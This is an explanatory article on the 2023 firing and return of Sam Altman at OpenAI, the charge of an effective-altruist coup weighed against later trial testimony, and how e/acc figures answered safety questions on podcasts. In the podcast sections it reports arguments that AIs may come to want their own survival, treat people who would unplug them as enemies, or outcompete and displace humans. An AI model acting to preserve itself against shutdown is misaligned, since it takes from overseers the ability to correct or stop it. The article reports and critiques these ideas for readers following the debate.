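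Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to EA-linked organisations and AI companies, conceded to Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary schemes of this kind were, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". His words helped the case against EA-minded boards. But if companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves, the case for government regulation is stronger, and e/acc speakers opposed such regulation.

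Governments showed little sign of losing interest in AI safety. In December The Free Press declared that "the e/accs are in control" of OpenAI, but the same article complained that effective altruists dominated policy discussions in Washington. It quoted Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who said that month that the United States could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI because it was too dangerous. Altman's victory at OpenAI was also incomplete. He and Brockman lost their seats on the board, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman had to accept an investigation into the events around his firing.

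Some critics of the technology industry alleged a conspiracy against OpenAI's nonprofit rather than against Altman. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" who had stripped a nonprofit of its power because they disliked its choice of chief executive. The article agreed with Verdon's friends that e/acc had won.

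### How safety advocates and effective altruists replied

Effective altruists argued about the firing almost as soon as they heard of it. One wrote that he was glad if the board had fired Altman for taking the company in an unsafe direction, because it meant that shareholder value did not decide everything. Another answered that the board had been grossly unprofessional, that its statement came close to defamation, and that Altman could simply start a new company. A third called it a repeat of the FTX scandal, with effective altruists once again in charge of billions and behaving irresponsibly. Someone else replied that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its valuation, and that nobody yet knew enough to judge them.

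The weakness of the conditional defence was that its supporters shared Verdon's assumption about the motive and disagreed only about whether it was good. When Shear denied that safety was the reason, at least one participant admitted that his own theory had collapsed.

Zvi wrote that the directors had the right to act, since OpenAI's structure existed for exactly such a situation, but that they had "massively botched" the removal. He also disagreed that the conflict was between a doomer board and an accelerationist chief executive. Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and had told Congress that he took the risk seriously. Shear doesn't fit that division very well either. Dazed (2023) reproduced a post from August in which he called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building AI at human level.

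Readers of Zvi's second account argued about what else the board could have done. One thought the four directors who fired Altman should have called a meeting of all six and let him answer. This reader suspected the directors feared he would persuade one of them to change sides, and compared them to people guarding a hostile superintelligence, who must shut it down before it can speak. The Center for AI Safety's December newsletter, *AISN #27*, recounted Altman's dispute with Toner, the employees' revolt and the settlement without mentioning effective altruism.

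### Why the story spread

The board gave almost no reasons, and company officials' few explanations mainly ruled out possible causes. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* observed that other narratives filled the gap, one of the loudest being a fight between EA and e/acc. Platformer thought the directors' silence had made Altman the hero. Zvi suggested two reasons for that silence. If the directors had no single damning example, critics would have judged a list of ten examples by its weakest item, and giving details might also have exposed the directors to lawsuits.

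The directors said so little that accounts of their views often came from their opponents. The employees wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Solana, citing the New York Times, attributed the remark to Toner and recast it as a claim that destroying OpenAI would fulfil her mission as a director. Zvi read it as a bargaining position. OpenAI's purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and a director could reasonably think that having no OpenAI would serve that purpose better than having one wholly under Altman's control.

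The public had also heard a similar story a year earlier, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been EA's most famous donor and was now awaiting sentencing for fraud. Roberts opened his article by noting that both crises happened in November and involved a company founder named Sam. Semafor called the OpenAI crisis the movement's second in a year. Obsolete called the comparison nearly backwards. Bankman-Fried had answered to almost nobody, and when employees close to EA tried to force him out of his trading firm in 2018, they lacked the power and resigned. Altman did answer to a board, and people were now blaming EA because the board had tried to use its power.

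### What people did with it afterwards

Verdon took the story as a reason to choose directors by their beliefs. Investors who were angry about the firing wanted directors with money at stake. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace OpenAI's directors, and wanted the nonprofit converted into an ordinary company. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor, wrote in The Information that the wrong boards can damage companies, and blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. At a conference the week before the crisis, he had dismissed questions about OpenAI's unusual structure, asking who cared when the aim was to change the world. The story of an EA plot made it easier to argue for directors with money at stake, although that argument does not depend on whether there was a plot.

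Solana asked the anonymous accounts that had cheered for Altman whether a powerful AI would really be better off with Microsoft, a huge corporation close to the government, than with well-meaning "Rationalists". He answered "probably", but wondered whether his own side had become a cult too.

By December The Free Press was presenting the five days as a contest between EA and e/acc for the soul of Silicon Valley. An unnamed source told it that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", but one source is weak evidence for the views of several hundred people. Many of the employees also stood to lose money, because the firing had derailed a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the company's work on controlling superintelligent AI, had also called on the board to resign.

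When OpenAI later named more directors, a participant in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, a discussion among effective altruists, complained that an attempted EA coup had become many people's "cached explanation" for the firing, the one they give without thinking. He considered it false, but blamed his own movement for explaining itself so badly.

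## Does the evidence show an effective altruist coup at OpenAI?

When e/acc accounts blamed Sam Altman's firing on an effective altruist plot, almost nobody outside OpenAI's board knew why it had fired him. Much more evidence has come out since. A law firm interviewed dozens of witnesses over the following winter. Former directors and executives later testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose.

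Some of this evidence fits the claim of an effective altruist coup. Two of the four directors had ties to effective altruism, some of the board's complaints concerned safety, and within two days of the firing the directors were discussing a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But the push to remove Altman began with two of his own executives, whose complaints were mostly about honesty and management. No witness described a plan to take over the company for a cause.

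### The four directors

OpenAI (2023) listed the remaining directors and their jobs when it announced Altman's firing, and did not mention effective altruism. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that, the day before the announcement, all four had signed the document dismissing him.

| Director | Job in 2023 | Ties to effective altruism | Part in the firing |
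|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank | Had worked at Open Philanthropy | Heard Sutskever's concerns, voted to dismiss |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Sat on the board of Effective Ventures | Voted to dismiss |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Worked with a major EA donor, but no known membership of the movement | Probably asked Sutskever for written evidence, voted to dismiss |
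| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known, though he worried about AI safety | Wrote the case against Altman, voted to dismiss, then backed his return |

Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, matters to the coup story because it connects her to Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy traced the connection when she questioned Sutskever in October 2025, as recorded in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Sutskever confirmed the family ties but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

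He testified that in 2023 he had dealt infrequently with Toner and McCauley, the two directors with EA ties, before he spoke to Toner about Altman's management. When Toner published her paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic that October, he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. It is hard to see him as a member of Toner's faction when this was only weeks before they voted together.

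### What the board and the law firm said

In its first statement, the board gave only one reason for removing Altman, that his lack of candour had hindered the directors' work. In a second statement that Sunday, it again accused him of undermining its ability to supervise the company. It did not complain in either statement that OpenAI was moving too fast. The directors first chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who already ran research, product and safety, as interim chief executive. They replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, who had spoken in favour of slowing AI down. By then, according to Toner, Murati had told them she would not serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision.

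In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. According to Fortune (2023), she said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale that month to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors, executives and advisers. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, and OpenAI's finances as causes.

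WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

These findings contradict the claim that the board wanted to slow AI down, but the company had a conflict of interest. It had already reinstated Altman when it commissioned the review, and it released a summary instead of the evidence. It also had commercial reasons to deny that its products had worried its directors, but no obvious reason to protect those directors from the charge of acting on ideology. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, later complained in court that the company hadn't told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw the review, but had been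 too far removed from it to judge its integrity.

Toner gave more detail in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. That month, she and McCauley also argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Toner had denied the previous December that the dispute was about safety, but one of her examples now concerned safety procedures. The two accounts are compatible if her objection was to being misinformed, but the second made it harder to say that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

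### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed case against Altman was a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before the vote. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was the appropriate response. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

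Sutskever said the request for the memo had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, as did its claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever that she heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. The memo also suggested several people the directors could talk to. Sutskever had not spoken to some of them and did not know whether anyone else had.

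Under questioning, Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This weakens the memo as proof that Altman lied, but it is still good evidence of why the directors acted, because they read it before they voted. Sutskever confirmed the accusations even though he had reasons to go easy on the company. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

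### The testimony at trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to distrust Altman, so they had the former directors explain at length why they had fired him. The jury watched much of this testimony on video.

Toner said there was no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors described the cause as "a pattern of behavior". Toner listed concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and two senior executives' complaints about his management. She said the decision began with a conversation in which Sutskever approached her with his concerns.

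Her example of poor communication was the release of ChatGPT. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis testified that the entire board voiced "extreme concern" about the release. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But she had no part in the firing and sent Altman a message of support afterwards.

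McCauley described three groups of concerns, which Piedmont Exedra summarised as resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that employees were copying his dishonesty. She also said Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Live coverage by Field and Lopatto (2026) identified that director as Sutskever. If McCauley is right, Altman was using false information to influence who sat on the board that supervised him, which a director could object to regardless of her views on AI.

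Murati's evidence fits the coup story less well than anyone else's. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he had sometimes deceived her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. She called her concerns "completely management related". In September 2022, more than a year before the firing, she wrote him a list of complaints about constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to do everything quickly.

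Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, had the first signature on the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Toner complained that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind". If the board members had been planning a coup, they would presumably have secured Murati's support before announcing her appointment.

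Altman rejected the accusations, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes his testimony that the firing had felt like "an incredible betrayal".

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez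 Rogers accepted it the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

The case was about promises to Musk and the duties of a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to the board or why the directors fired him. It doesn't show that the jury found Altman honest or accepted the testimony his critics cite.

Musk had his own theory of a coup, in which Microsoft helped engineer the events of 2023 and seize the board. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees after the firing to tell them of "an evil coup". The jury did not rule on either version.

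### Safety among the complaints

Testimony and reporting show that safety was among the directors' concerns, which is a separate question from whether an ideological group acted on a plan. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

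Another complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced shortly before the firing. According to Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review*, Murati testified that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board, which assesses risky releases. In a section of his memo on the same subject, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of another executive, Jason Kwon. But Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against one.

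In each of these cases the directors could object to the false report without thinking the model dangerous. At trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had told others that none was necessary. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his point doesn't depend on his impartiality, because a board that receives false information about safety reviews can't judge whether the company is taking too much risk or too little.

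This also fits WilmerHale's finding, since the firm could rule out worries about product safety as the reason for the decision and still accept that some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety procedures. It is unclear from its summary whether the firm examined those incidents.

The directors were also concerned about AI safety, however. McCauley said she doubted the board's control over the business just when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". During the negotiations over Altman's return, Murati texted him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities). She was summarizing their position in the middle of a crisis, but her account is consistent with Sutskever's testimony that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating AGI safely.

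Sutskever also confirmed that Toner was the one who said the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, and recalled that she put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

Her remark does not address how fast AI should advance. The available testimony shows that the directors wanted a chief executive they could trust with a dangerous technology. It contains no proposal to halt a project, delay a model or cut research.

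### The talks with Anthropic

The episode that best fits the coup story came on the weekend after the firing. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

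Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. When his deposition became public, Toner disputed his account on social media, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At trial she agreed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

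A director who had worked at Open Philanthropy wanted to give OpenAI to a rival that she had just praised in print and that employed relatives of Open Philanthropy's co-founder in senior positions. Someone who believes in the coup can make a reasonable case from this. The public knew little of it in 2023, and it makes Verdon's suspicion look less fanciful than when he first voiced it.

But the timing suggests that the directors were improvising. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* summarises Toner's explanation that OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign and Murati was no longer willing to lead the company. If the directors had fired Altman to bring in Anthropic, they would have had good reason to settle the practical obstacles beforehand. Sutskever also recalled that none of the other directors, including D'Angelo, opposed the idea, which suggests that it could appeal to someone outside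 EA.

Sutskever's memo is further evidence against a plot on Anthropic's behalf, because he thought Altman had been too soft on Dario Amodei, who would have replaced Altman. One complaint in the memo dated from when Amodei still worked at OpenAI and wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, and said in his deposition that Altman should have refused them outright.

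It is also unclear whether a merger would have slowed AI down. It would have ended the competition between two leading laboratories, which many safety advocates would welcome, but it would have combined their researchers and computers under a company that builds the same kind of system.

### How much of it was planned

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He told Eddy he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became possible after several directors left in quick succession. He rejected the word "planning" because the removal had not been feasible for most of that time. According to Reuters, he also said he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time".

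The vote was therefore less sudden than it looked from outside. "Coup" is a fair description if it means any secret effort by insiders to remove a leader without warning, except that these insiders had the legal authority to do it. Verdon claimed that effective altruists had entered OpenAI to take it over. But the co-founder who waited for a majority had no known ties to EA, and most of his evidence came from Murati, who did not want Altman to go.

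McCauley joined the board in November 2018 and Toner in 2021. If they had joined as infiltrators, they would have had between two and five years to prepare, but the directors prepared very little. According to Toner's testimony, as Field and Lopatto reported it, the directors did not give Altman or Brockman a hearing, look at either man's personnel file, or consult investors or customers. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

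Carelessness doesn't rule out a conspiracy, but the case for infiltration needs positive evidence, such as a message in which people inside or outside the board discussed taking control of OpenAI for the movement. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI's had both questioned the participants under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers had a strong incentive to find such a message. When Eddy questioned Sutskever about Toner's connections, the ones that came up were a former employer and a marriage.

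### Did the discredit last?

Effective altruism and AI safety suffered reputational damage in November 2023. It is harder to say whether the damage lasted, because nothing in the trial measured what people think of either.

Inside OpenAI, people concerned with safety did lose influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified that the directors appointed after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. She said OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024 and disbanded the team working on the control of superintelligent systems. But she had watched the company shift from research to commercial products over several years, so the failed firing may have sped up a change that was already under way.

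Outside the company, the trial turned attention back to Altman. His exchange with Murati, in which he asked whether things were going well or badly and she replied "Sam this is very bad", inspired internet jokes. Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that Altman had more to lose than anyone else involved, even if Musk lost the case. They added that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's connections to effective altruism had evidently not ruined its standing with investors. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thought the trial was "not looking good for any of them" and regretted its effect on an industry that the public already viewed badly.

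## What do e/acc leaders say in long podcast interviews, and how hard are they pressed?

Within weeks of Altman's return to OpenAI, Verdon was discussing Altman's firing on podcasts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology", meaning the wish to slow AI down. He later said that effective altruists were "literally controlling" OpenAI's board, although the company had by then agreed to replace it. Fridman did not challenge either remark. Unlike a debate opponent, who has a reason to ask for evidence, an interviewer can follow up on whichever part of an answer interests him.

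### Fridman's questions about safety

Fridman released his interview with Verdon on 29 December 2023. It lasts almost three hours, and one stretch of about 35 minutes deals with the dangers of AI and what to do about them. Fridman first asked whether developers should allow for danger after Verdon had talked for more than half an hour about physics, his pseudonym and free speech. In their debate, Hotz and Leahy each had ten minutes for an opening statement.

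Fridman read out four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers, and asked whether Verdon agreed with any of them. The proposals would give independent auditors access to AI laboratories, have governments and companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, require companies to adopt safety measures if they found dangerous capabilities in their models, and make companies liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

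Verdon called the figure for safety spending "very arbitrary" and said that companies would spend whatever it took to make their products reliable enough to sell. Fridman had asked about a policy, but Verdon answered with a prediction that auditing firms would appear without a law because customers would want proof of reliability. Before Fridman brought out the list, Verdon had said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He never mentioned the measure on dangerous capabilities. Instead, he warned of a cartel between government and the big AI companies and called for "separation of AI and state". Fridman next asked about monopolies rather than the measure Verdon had skipped.

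The measure Verdon skipped covers cases that his other answers, customer choice and liability, miss. Customers reject products that fail them, but a customer who wants to make a pathogen would not reject a model that helps, and the eventual victims have no say in the sale. Liability applies only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

### Wolves, dogs and natural selection

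Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process, but thinks natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction.

Verdon answered this question directly, saying that the market already selects among AIs. In his view, a model is alive, in a sense, while a company runs copies of it, and companies run the models that people find useful. He compared this with the way "we domesticated wolves and turned them into dogs", and expected similar breeding to produce "highly aligned AI". He also thought that people working with AI would be a powerful combination, and said it was not clear to him that AI alone would displace it.

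The comparison with dog breeding holds only as long as people do the selecting. Breeders chose which dogs reproduced, and the dogs never became more intelligent than the breeders. Fridman replied that people were applying the selection pressure "right now", but that AI might grow so quickly that nobody could anticipate the consequences, and that the damage could be very large. Verdon answered with "the scale of the upside", and Fridman said yes. Verdon then described a choice between spreading to other planets with AI's help and never creating the technology. Although he had answered Hendrycks, he did not answer Fridman's objection, and neither man mentioned dog breeding again.

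Verdon had also undermined the comparison a minute before he made it, by saying that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If selection favors growth, people will last only while they contribute to it, which is close to what Hendrycks fears. Fridman did not compare the two statements.

### Is there a middle ground?

When Fridman asked whether there was anything between a complete stop and "all systems go", Verdon said that "the market will exhibit caution", since nobody invests in things that harm them. Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation, bad faith and poor information. Verdon replied that this was why people needed free speech and free information, and Fridman moved on to his next topic. Verdon's reply only partly meets the objection, because free speech helps buyers share what they know but doesn't tell them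 what a company conceals or has never tested for.

Verdon was more conciliatory about an hour later, when discussing Buterin's d/acc. He said that between centralisation and decentralisation "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle", and that he had built a movement at one extreme to shift the range of opinion in Silicon Valley. Near the end he said that if no one were working on AI safety, he would probably be in favour of it. On this account, e/acc is a counterweight, and Verdon wants other people to supply some caution. Fridman did not ask how he would know when the balance was right.

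### The refusal to give a p(doom)

When Fridman asked for the probability that AI eventually kills all or most people, Verdon declined to give one, saying that people imagine bad futures too readily and that the world is too chaotic to forecast. Fridman then stopped asking for a number and asked whether human nature at least tended towards such an outcome. Verdon instead discussed the concentration of AI in very few hands, which he considered much more likely than anything inspired by *The Terminator*, even though he had just declined to estimate the risk of AI killing most people.

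Fridman then asked whether an AI could itself become the dictator. Verdon doubted it, saying that if 10,000 people in a company reported to a single chief executive, even an AI in that post would struggle to absorb all the information and act on it. Fridman replied that he hoped AI would not fail in ways that human organisations don't, "because you're describing human systems mostly right now", and Verdon said "Right".

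That was Fridman's most probing remark, since Verdon's confidence in markets, companies and rival powers comes from watching people. But Fridman phrased it as a hope, then added another: that competitors would emerge if one company got a monopoly. Verdon answered the second by listing Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

Towards the end of the interview, Fridman said he was sceptical of any attempt to reduce human civilisation to an equation. Verdon answered that people have to obey thermodynamics, like gravity, whether or not they believe in it. If growth is that unavoidable, it is hard to see why it needs a movement to promote it. Fridman objected that people interpret even physics to suit themselves. Verdon replied, "We invite skepticism," and Fridman moved on to ask what had gone wrong with effective altruism.

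### Happiness, cancer and violence on Bankless

The hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, had interviewed Yudkowsky a year before they interviewed Verdon, and their questions suggest that they knew e/acc's weak points. The chapter list for the February 2024 episode includes "Maximizing Human Happiness?" (ten minutes), "Forgetting Society's Bottom Half" (six and a half), "Cancer Also Grows?" (six) and "e/acc vs. Decels…Violence?" (three). These are objections to the doctrine itself, which Fridman had spent little time on. But the hosts were not hostile. They called the episode "Why e/acc Is Right" and listed interviews with safety advocates under the heading "The Decels".

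Verdon measures progress by energy, which makes happiness a problem for him. Six weeks earlier he had told Fridman that effective altruists count "hedons", or units of pleasure, and that maximising these would leave people scrolling TikTok forever. He said energy use is objective and hard to game. By 2026 he had a fuller argument, which he gave on Manifold. He argued that pain is a sign that an animal may be about to die, so pleasure and pain are rough estimates of its chances of persisting. He would rather measure persistence directly.

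This may explain why pain evolved, but it doesn't show that pain matters only as a warning. Few people think morphine is wasted on someone who is dying, even though it won't help them survive. Energy use is also easier to game than Verdon suggested, because a country could raise it by heating empty buildings.

The objection about cancer is that growth cannot be good in itself, since tumours grow too. A commenter on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* made the same point about that debate, writing that cancer "has a well-known tendency to kill its host". Verdon's later emphasis on persistence gives him a possible answer. A tumour that kills its host dies with it, so someone who wants civilisation to last as long as possible can condemn cancer without giving up the argument from physics. But if growth is good only when it helps civilisation last, Verdon has to show that building AI quickly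 does so, which safety advocates dispute.

On Manifold, Verdon said that if AIs ever came to care about their own survival, people who wanted to unplug them and bomb data centres would make enemies of them. He sees this as one way that fear of AI could bring about the outcome people fear.

### The charge that predictions of doom are hyperstition

Steve Hsu recorded the Manifold interview at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that AI safety groups use, and released it in July 2026. According to Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he recorded it jointly with John Greer and Lei Huang for their documentary, *Machine God*. Hsu made his sympathies clear by complaining that his colleagues' pessimism had made the film "doomer-ish" and joking that they had barricaded the door against an army of doomers.

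He began by asking what Verdon would say to someone at a party who feared that AI would kill everyone. Verdon said he would ask whether they had an anxiety disorder, then took it back. He argued instead that the brain both predicts the world and steers it towards what it expects, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He concluded that people would make doom much less likely if they stopped thinking about it.

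Verdon gave several examples. One was that people who study dangerous viruses may let one escape. That can happen, but through a laboratory accident, which someone who isn't worried about viruses can have too. He said that an AI company had likewise trained a model for cyberattacks and then got into trouble with the American government, an allusion to Anthropic and its models Mythos and Fable. He gave no evidence that the company's fears had led to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that is good enough at programming can find security flaws without being trained to attack anyone.

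Greer, who joined towards the end, gave a better example. He asked whether doomers deserved some credit for today's AI, because Altman had thanked Yudkowsky and people at Lighthaven had admitted helping to push the technology forward. Verdon agreed. He said that vivid descriptions of human-level AI persuaded the heads of the labs that it would be an enormously valuable product, and that the movement then provided them with clever recruits. The evidence for this is stronger because some safety advocates accept it themselves. But the executives he describes were attracted by the prospect of a powerful product and did not have to believe in doom. Most of the story would be the same if the warnings had been correct.

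The example of people who bomb data centres assumes that machines want to survive. Verdon said in the same answer that present systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", and accused doomers of imagining them as greedy humans. But he also argued that every system tries to maximise its persistence, and he had told Fridman that the market subjects AIs to natural selection. If these last two claims are true, AIs could come to want to survive whether or not anyone threatens them.

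Predicting a disaster can also help people prevent it. In his interview with Fridman, Verdon praised satellites that warn of solar flares. He described to Hsu a future civilisation that slowed its technology, persuaded itself that asteroids were not worth thinking about, and was then wiped out by one. In that story, people die because they do not worry enough. He had also told Fridman that "anxiety is good", after Fridman remarked that he works best when he is afraid of missing a deadline.

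The charge applies to Verdon's own warnings too. When Hsu asked what would happen if doomers got their way, Verdon said he almost didn't want to think about it, for fear of giving them ideas. He then described a world government that uses a single AI to manufacture public consent, at more length than he gave to any disaster caused by AI alone. By his own theory, describing such a government should make it more likely. Neither Hsu nor Greer pointed this out.

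### Hsu's objections and the question about a pause

Hsu did present the safety side's case, though usually in the voice of a doomer he disagreed with. The doomer accepts that intelligence may naturally increase, but is attached to his "ape body" and says that "if humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that". Verdon talked about genes and ideas competing to survive, a morality that applies to any kind of matter, and whether machines might be conscious. Then he asked, "What was your question again?" Hsu said Verdon had addressed it "a little bit". When Hsu raised the objection again, Verdon replied that people must "accelerate or die". Verdon explained why people want humanity to continue, but gave them no reason to accept its replacement.

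Hsu's best objection concerned variance, the range of outcomes that Verdon wants to keep wide. Hsu suggested that doomers would welcome as much variance as possible if they could reduce the chance of the very worst results. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because anyone who removes the extremes also removes the breakthroughs. But investors routinely make that trade when they buy options that limit their losses without capping their gains. Verdon later compared civilisation to the stock market, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. However, people who lose everything have nothing left to compound. If a bet has a 90% chance each year of doubling a player's money and a 10% chance of taking all of it, the average stake grows by 80% a year, but after twenty years 88% of the players have nothing.

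Many people at Lighthaven wanted a global pause. Greer asked the hardest question about policy, which was whether Verdon would want China to continue or stop as well if the United States stopped developing the most advanced AI. Two of Verdon's principles support opposite answers. He believes that progress must not stop anywhere, which is a reason to want China to continue, but also that no country should get far ahead of the others, which is a reason to want it to stop.

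Greer had asked what Verdon would want, but Verdon instead predicted that even if both countries agreed to a pause, they would secretly break it because there was too much to gain. He then rejected comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and called for something like the Second Amendment for computing power, so that citizens could own AI as Americans may own guns. "That's great," Greer said, and asked for his favourite film. Verdon first named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Greer pointed out that the AI in it does not behave very well.

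The hosts also failed to press Verdon on a real change of mind. He said that he used to favour decentralisation without exception but now saw a need for balance. He argued that because very little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should send only very simple instructions back down, as the Federal Reserve does when it makes a single choice and leaves the rest to companies. Greer told Verdon that he ought to become an American. Someone who wanted to regulate AI might have asked what the equivalent choice would be for AI, such as a limit on computing power.

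### Andreessen with a worried host and with friendly ones

Marc Andreessen faced a host who disagreed with him when he went on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, in June 2023. Harris takes the risk of extinction seriously. Andreessen told him that existential risk from AI was a category error and a superstition, according to a summary of the episode. A category error is treating something as a kind of thing it is not, in this case treating software as a creature with its own motives. Verdon similarly complains about people who imagine machines as greedy humans.

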